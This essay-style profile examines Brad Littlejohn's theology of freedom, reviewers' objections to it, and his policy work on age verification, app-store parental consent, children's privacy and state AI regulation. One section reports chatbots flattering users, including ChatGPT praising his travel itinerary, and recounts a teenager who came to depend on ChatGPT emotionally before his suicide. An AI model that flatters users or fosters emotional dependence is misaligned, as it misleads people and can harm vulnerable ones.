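Spiritual freedom makes moral and political freedom possible, according to a passage quoted in The Gospel Coalition's review. Moral and political freedom then support each other, because a free government needs citizens who can control themselves, and good laws help to form such citizens. In a passage that Grant Sutherland quotes in Mere Orthodoxy, Littlejohn describes the reverse, in which "slavish people" demand slavish institutions and those institutions make the people worse. He thinks this is happening now, and that a religious revival would not stop it without better political ideas.

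This is why he believes that removing constraints can leave a person less free. People's desires conflict, so someone who gives way to one of them, as an addict does, loses the power to pursue the others. Sin also makes people less free, even without outside interference. It leaves them wanting to forget their past out of guilt, seeing their present efforts as futile, and fearing the future. Some valuable choices also require accepting limits, as a good marriage requires giving up all other possible spouses.

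Reviewers found weaknesses in this part of the book. Public Discourse (2025) objected that Littlejohn relied too much on one early work by Luther, *The Freedom of a Christian* (1520), and so separated spiritual freedom from moral duty more sharply than many later Protestants did. Sutherland, otherwise enthusiastic, said that the Stoics sought to have the right desires rather than, as Littlejohn suggests, to rise above desire. The reviewer for The Gospel Coalition Canada quoted his claim that "clinical depression is simply a vivid manifestation of our sin nature" and called the passage clumsy, a mild criticism given that the claim could easily lead a depressed reader to mistake an illness for a spiritual failing.

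### The football team

Littlejohn's chapter on politics contrasts two traditions. In a politics of rights, the government secures each person's space to pursue private aims. In a politics of right, the law also promotes a virtuous life. The chapter's opening, published by Mere Orthodoxy as *Political Freedom Between Right and Rights* (2025), compares both to sports. The first is like a huge field where everyone spray-paints lines and one referee has to manage baseball, football, soccer and golf at once. The second is like a well-coached football team. Its players are free to run a brilliant touchdown play because they keep to the rules and follow their coach and quarterback, whereas they would lose if they all pursued their own purposes.

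The football example illustrates well how rules can create the thing people want to do. Nobody can score a touchdown in an empty field, because touchdowns exist only under the rules of football. The example also shows how following a leader lets a group do what none of its members could do alone.

The team analogy works much less well for a country. Players choose to join a team, can leave it, and all want to win. Most citizens are born into their country and disagree about what winning would be. A public park can also give baseball and soccer separate pitches, which is roughly what liberals propose. The coach is the hardest part of the analogy to defend, because he gives orders at his own discretion, and Littlejohn argues in the same chapter that the real danger to freedom is arbitrary authority, which no law restrains.

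He does not fully endorse the politics of right, which he says excluded women, slaves and "barbarians" and tempted rulers towards totalitarianism. According to Public Discourse, he would pursue its moral aims through literacy, conscience and social norms instead of the state. He calls his own position the "liberty of law". The example of the rulebook illustrates this position better than the example of the coach.

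### Phones, medicine and shopping

Littlejohn regards technology as a gift from God that eases the hardships of a fallen world and helps people to govern the earth. But people also use it to escape their limits as creatures, and he thinks digital technology is especially dangerous in this respect. Fowler's University Bookman review, *Called to Freedom*, quotes his description of people who cannot stop swiping or protect their time, and who forget after half an hour online what they were looking for. Littlejohn concludes that "freedom is actually constituted by limits". He wants to curb children's use of technology and urges adults to return to worship, prayer and reading, but does not give rules for each device.

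This is his most persuasive case, because the people he describes meant to look something up and did not do it, so they failed by their own standards. His treatment of medicine is more contentious. He argues that doctors once restored the body's natural functions and now increasingly use technology to give patients what they want. Veith's examples are abortion, the removal of sex organs and euthanasia. A patient who chooses one of these may have done what he or she intended. Littlejohn needs a stronger definition of freedom to call that patient unfree, and in his conclusion he describes freedom as "the conformity of the soul to reality". Readers who disagree with him about what human nature requires have no reason to accept that definition.

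Littlejohn uses both ideas in the chapter on markets, where he argues that more choices do not always make people freer, particularly when algorithms nudge them towards a purchase. He fears that consumerism keeps adults childish and unable to put off pleasures, as they must in marriage and in raising children. He does not want to return to the days when indoor plumbing was a luxury, and recommends "grateful detachment" from wealth. The reviewer for The Gospel Coalition thought he underrated the ways markets let people serve one another.

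### May the state make people free?

Berlin warned in 1958 that rulers could use positive liberty to justify coercion by claiming to know what people would want if they were wiser. VanDrunen raised a related objection in *Would You Rather Be Free from Sin or from State Regulation?* (2025), his review of the book for Christianity Today. He praised much of the book and agreed that a virtuous Christian in prison is better off than an addict who is free. But he thought Littlejohn sometimes jumped from the claim that people without virtue use their freedoms badly to the claim that officials may restrict those freedoms.

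VanDrunen especially disliked Littlejohn's description of rulers as "fathers of their people". Fathers control the smallest details of their children's lives, so the comparison could justify almost any regulation. It also treats citizens as children, although Littlejohn wants them to be mature and self-governing.

Littlejohn and VanDrunen disagree most sharply over religion. Littlejohn sympathises with an older Protestant theory that rulers cannot coerce the conscience but may, in principle, enforce all Ten Commandments, including those on worship. He writes that liberty of conscience does not automatically bring liberty to worship or seek converts. VanDrunen replies that a ruler cannot learn from natural law which religion to support, because nature does not reveal the Trinity or the atonement.

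Littlejohn's main answer is prudence. He says rulers have strong theological and practical grounds for protecting conscience generously, and are often wise not to use all their power. He also credits the spread of education after the Reformation with allowing persuasion to replace force. This makes him far more tolerant in practice than in theory, but it leaves a non-Christian congregation dependent on the ruler's good judgement.

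Littlejohn has a better answer in his account of law, which he says should grow out of a people's customs and consent. VanDrunen admired this idea and wished Littlejohn had developed it, because a people can form its own customs only if the government leaves it considerable room.

During the pandemic, these views became relevant to Christians who had never thought of themselves as dissenters. A reviewer in Public Discourse took Littlejohn to imply that Covid restrictions rested on the same authority as fire codes, so that Christians who resisted them were confusing spiritual freedom with a thing indifferent. The reviewer objected that many Christian protesters have appealed instead to the legal rights of churches or the political rights of citizens. A church that believes its government has broken the law is making a different complaint from a minister who dislikes the surplice, and Littlejohn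 ought to consider that complaint under his own idea of "liberty of law."

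## From EPPC to American Compass, technology, children and AI

The Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC) announced on 1 March 2022, in *EPPC Welcomes Brad Littlejohn as Fellow in Evangelicals in Civic Life Program*, that Littlejohn would study the intellectual and historical causes of a breakdown in public trust, social cohesion and sound government. It did not hire him to write about digital technology, which came last in the announcement's list of subjects he had written about, after freedom of conscience and property rights. Trueman, one of the Biola debaters, was already a fellow in the same programme.

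By early 2025, technology was his main subject. According to his author page at The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, he was a fellow in EPPC's Technology and Human Flourishing programme when it published his essay "Stop Hacking Humans" on 27 January 2025. Nearly all the 2025 columns on his page at WORLD, a Christian news magazine, are about technology.

He moved to American Compass between that January and September 2025, when his WORLD article *The right's looming war over AI* appeared with the organization in his byline. His title there was Director of Programs and Education, which he still used in the spring of 2026. American Compass's staff page now lists him as Program Director and Policy Advisor. He also sits on the board of the Digital Childhood Institute, a group concerned with children's online safety, and advises it on building coalitions.

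### Steering the river

Clare Morell's author page at *The New Atlantis* also lists "Stop Hacking Humans". The essay covers surrogacy, smartphones, gender surgery and euthanasia, which the journal's summary describes as ways of using technology to "shortcut human nature". Morell directed the EPPC programme and wrote *The Tech Exit*, a guide to freeing children and teenagers from smartphones.

In 2026 Littlejohn reprinted its central metaphor, which compares markets to rivers. Both take the easiest course and can wash away whole communities if nobody intervenes. Nobody can stop a river, but the US Army Corps of Engineers can close off some routes and let the water cut a longer one. Littlejohn argues that governments should do the same with technology by blocking the cheapest ways to profit from human weakness.

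This is a good answer to people who ask whether he is for or against innovation, a question he thinks the industry's defenders use to discredit its critics. It doesn't settle what direction innovation should take. The medical examples are as contentious here as in *Called to Freedom*, so an agenda that treats them and smartphones as one problem has fewer supporters than a campaign about smartphones alone.

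### Age checks for pornography

The campaign against online pornography had a narrower aim and more success. It relied mainly on age-verification laws, which require online services to check that users are old enough before giving them access. Louisiana passed the first of the recent laws in 2022, covering websites where at least a third of the content is harmful to minors. About two dozen states followed, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld Texas's version by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*.

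Littlejohn wrote about the case in Commonplace, the magazine of his new employer, American Compass, and in his own newsletter. Reletter's directory entry for the newsletter, *Commonwealth Dispatches*, lists Morell as co-author. In WORLD he asked whether the ruling would encourage wider regulation of the internet. American Compass was also working on how to make age checks effective, and held an Age Verification Summit with the Heritage Foundation and the Foundation for American Innovation, two other right-leaning think tanks.

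American Compass's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes him as writing about the harm that pornography does to "children and adults alike". Opponents of these laws object that age checks also deter adults from material they have a right to see. Someone who thinks the material harms adults has less reason to regret that effect, so opponents have some reason to doubt that such a campaigner is concerned only with children.

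### From content to contract

Age-gating pornography leaves most of the internet uncovered, and laws that go further have fared poorly in court. Littlejohn proposes a way around this problem in *Age-Gating for Contract, Not Content*, a policy brief that American Compass published in the spring of 2026.

The difficulty comes from the First Amendment. When a law restricts speech for its content, American judges usually apply "strict scrutiny", a test few laws pass, under which the state must show a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. The Supreme Court applied a milder test in the Texas case because states have clear authority to keep obscene material from children, but they lack such clear authority over a social media feed, most of which is lawful and harmless.

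Littlejohn sorts the existing age-verification laws into three groups, and their fortunes as of spring 2026 differed a good deal:

| What the law covers | Where it has passed | What the courts have done |
|---|---|---|
| Pornography sites | Louisiana, then about two dozen states | The Supreme Court upheld Texas's law |
| Social media accounts for minors | Nine states, usually with a minimum age of 16 | Judges quickly blocked nearly all of them, though appeal courts let some take effect |
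| App stores | Utah, Texas and Louisiana | A federal judge blocked Texas's law, and the state appealed |

He thinks the social media laws could be seen as business regulations, since they govern who may open an account. But they apply only to "social media", so judges have tended to see them as an attempt to keep children from a particular kind of speech.

His alternative starts with the terms of service that people accept when they open an account or install an app. A contract exists when two parties exchange something of value. Children who install a free app give the company their data, which it uses to sell advertising and refine its algorithms. Littlejohn cites Instagram's estimate that each teenage user is worth $270 over a lifetime. He therefore argues that the terms are a contract even though no money changes hands.

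Littlejohn then draws on the infancy doctrine, an old rule of contract law that lets minors back out of most agreements they make. Because of it, businesses that want a reliable agreement ask for a parent's consent, as banks do before opening an account for a child. Littlejohn would require the same consent online, with the parent as a "co-signer". The requirement would apply to a Bible app as much as to TikTok, so a judge would not have to consider which speech the state dislikes.

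The App Store Accountability Act, which Senator Mike Lee introduced in May 2025, would put the idea into practice. It would require Apple and Google to sort users by age and link every minor's account to a parent's. App ratings would have to describe each app's content clearly for parents, who would have to approve each download and in-app purchase. Littlejohn wants Congress to pass the bill unchanged. He opposes the Parents over Platforms Act, a rival bill that Apple and Google support, because it would make most of these duties voluntary and accept children's word about their age.

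He would also rewrite COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, which bars companies from collecting data on children under 13 without a parent's consent. In practice, most platforms just ask for a date of birth. Until early 2026, Google emailed children on their thirteenth birthday to invite them to take over their accounts and switch off parental controls. Littlejohn would raise the age to at least 16, and ideally 18. Companies that ought to know a user is a child could no longer claim not to know, and the law would also cover AI systems that train on children's data.

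### Does the argument work?

Its weakest point is the move from the infancy doctrine to a duty to get parental consent. The doctrine protects children by letting them cancel a bad bargain. Under it, a shop can still sell a comic to a twelve-year-old without asking a parent. A legislature can add a consent requirement, but that requirement needs its own justification.

A law that regulates contracts can also restrict speech. A newspaper subscription is a contract, and a law requiring every sixteen-year-old to get a parent's signature before subscribing would affect what sixteen-year-olds read. Littlejohn quotes Justice Clarence Thomas's view that the founding generation recognised no right to speak to minors without going through their parents. But Thomas was dissenting in a 2011 case in which the majority struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, even though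 the ban regulated commercial sales. Littlejohn can fairly reply that California singled out violent games, whereas the app store bill covers all apps.

Judge Robert Pitman blocked the Texas app store law after a technology trade association sued. He treated it as a restriction based on content, pointing to its exemptions for certain apps, including some that give access to public services. He also objected that it restricted speech that could not plausibly hurt a child. Littlejohn's brief came out later, so Pitman was not responding to it.

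Littlejohn answers that the judge almost ignored the law's central purpose, which was to stop children entering commercial relationships without their parents, however harmless the product. He adds that the federal bill leaves out the exemptions, and he predicted that Texas would win on appeal, as it had in the pornography case. His point about exemptions is good, because Congress can draft around that problem. His reply about harmless speech is less convincing. If the law is meant to cover harmless apps, the state has to explain why a teenager needs permission to use them, and saying that a contract is involved may not be enough.

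Littlejohn draws some of his legal support from Joel Thayer, an attorney who has argued that the app store rule is legally no different from other commercial regulation. Thayer sits on American Compass's advisory board, so his agreement provides little independent confirmation.

Privacy advocates also object that these laws threaten anonymity and make everyone, including adults, hand sensitive documents to companies they don't trust. Littlejohn replies that newer methods can prove a person's age without revealing who the person is. He says Apple and Google already hold age data, because a 2014 settlement between Apple and the Federal Trade Commission led them to control children's purchases, and that they would rarely need to ask for more. He finds it disingenuous for platforms to aim beauty advertisements at 13-year-old girls and then claim not to know which users are children.

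This largely addresses the worry about uploading a passport to every website by making two of the largest technology companies the gatekeepers for everyone else. That is an odd result for a campaign against the power of such companies.

It is also unclear whether the rule would make children safer. A child can open a browser instead of an app, but Littlejohn cites figures that apps account for 94% of use on mobile devices, and notes that phone browsers already have parental controls. He concedes that the bill would leave parents to resist the pressure for "must-have" apps such as Instagram, and treats it as a baseline while courts consider stricter bans. Parents who must approve every app, including calculators and weather apps, may also soon approve everything without looking.

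### The appeal of a flattering machine

*A Helper Corresponding to Him* (2025), an essay for Mere Orthodoxy, is Littlejohn's fullest account of why people confide in AI. It begins with a global study in which 42% of adults said they regularly used chatbots for emotional support or friendship. The usual explanation is loneliness, but Littlejohn thinks people also want to know that they have been useful to somebody.

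He gets this from the second chapter of Genesis, in which God sets Adam to work in the garden before creating Eve. The Hebrew phrase for Eve means something like a helper who stands opposite Adam, face to face. Littlejohn infers that people cannot be satisfied with their work until someone else has received it and is glad to have it. He thinks it is good in itself to want this. When a boss or teacher says "well done", the pleasure comes from having pleased another person.

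Office workers now submit their work through a screen and seldom see anyone smile at it. Social media offered them likes instead, which left them wanting more. Chatbots came next, and they praise almost everything. Littlejohn describes asking ChatGPT about a family trip to London. It called his itinerary a fantastic idea, and he felt a warm glow even though he knew it was flattering him.

The anecdote supports his argument better than the statistic does. It shows that praise can work on a sceptical adult who has not mistaken the machine for a person, so making chatbots sound less human would not solve the problem. The 42%, as he reports it, combines people who have no one else to talk to with people who have plenty of friends and sometimes ask a chatbot for advice. Littlejohn does not consider whether the second group is harmed.

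He wants law and public shaming to restrain companies that prey on vulnerable people, but he places more hope in the church as a community where people can see the good they do for one another. A more recent essay for the same magazine, "One Tool to Rule Them All", takes its epigraph, "men have become the tools of their tools", from Thoreau's *Walden*.

He turns to policy sooner when the subject is children. On the podcast episode *The Tech Revolution in America's Schools with Brad Littlejohn* (2025), he and Cass discussed toys that use AI to talk to small children, and schools adopting AI with little evidence that it helps anyone learn. In the article "Teaching to the Tech", he calls for high standards for companies that sell AI to schools, and argues that they would encourage innovation. The article opens with Adam Raine, a teenager who began using ChatGPT for homework, came to depend on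 it for emotional support, and later died by suicide.

Littlejohn's proposals do not fit Raine's case well. He has urged states to set age limits for AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as friends or lovers, but ChatGPT was not one of these. Requiring parental consent for each download might not have helped either, because most parents would approve a homework tool. Standards for how chatbots behave with children would have been more relevant, but Littlejohn has developed these in much less detail than his rules about access.

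### No preemption without protection

Most of the laws Littlejohn favours have come from the states, so he had a lot to lose in 2025 when Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. As part of President Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill", the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws that would also have cancelled those already in force. This was a sweeping form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

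Supporters of preemption argue that companies cannot easily build one product to fit fifty sets of rules, and that delay would help China. Littlejohn replied in *Fighting for a Better Future*, a newsletter post from April 2026, that Congress was offering no national standard to replace the state laws. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Littlejohn gives some of the credit to a group of conservatives, including himself, who had been organising on the messaging app Signal.

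There was less agreement than the margin suggests. The American Conservative's 2026 article *How AI Is Splitting the Right* divides the right into sceptics, techno-optimists and a large middle group that includes most elected Republicans and usually sides with the optimists. If that is right, many of the 99 could vote for a better-drafted ban.

Littlejohn expected another attempt, and in early September he convened a group he then named the Conservative AI Policy Coalition. It adopted the slogan "no preemption without protection". This position is more moderate than it sounds, because it would let Congress override the states once it has passed strong protections for families, workers and communities. It also turns the industry's complaint to the coalition's advantage, since the more that differing state laws cost companies, the more reason they have to accept a federal law with real duties.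 Littlejohn does not say how large those costs are, or how they might affect smaller firms in the meantime.

His WORLD column that month describes the same split. He contrasts a White House dinner where technology executives praised the president with a conservative conference a few blocks away, where Senator Josh Hawley attacked the wish to transcend human nature that he sees behind the AI boom. One speaker there called AI developers traitors to their nation. Littlejohn is more careful, writing that people can denounce a company's business model or ideology without denouncing the technology, and that politics should decide AI's direction while people can still steer it.

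Littlejohn was involved himself, and was soon planning a permanent organisation with help from Tim Estes, an AI entrepreneur whose speech he had quoted. They launched the Alliance for a Better Future on 23 March 2026, three days after the White House published its framework for AI. Axios, in *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026), called that framework "light-touch" and reported that the alliance planned to spend at least eight figures on lobbying and advertising that year. Its members include the Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies. Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell (2026) reported in The Daily Signal that Littlejohn chairs the alliance's policy council, and that a poll it released found 81% of voters in favour of government guardrails.

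By Littlejohn's account, he then went back to his day job at American Compass, which had supported the work. He still speaks for the cause, and told The American Conservative that AI was like a runaway train whose builders could not say where it was going. The magazine thought the sceptics lacked a coherent positive vision and that their proposals were sometimes vague, especially on jobs. The alliance can draw on bills that states have already passed on children, but its programme for workers is vaguer, as the magazine's criticism suggests. It promises to "incentivize innovation that augments human labor", yet Littlejohn's announcement names no tax, subsidy or rule that would do so.
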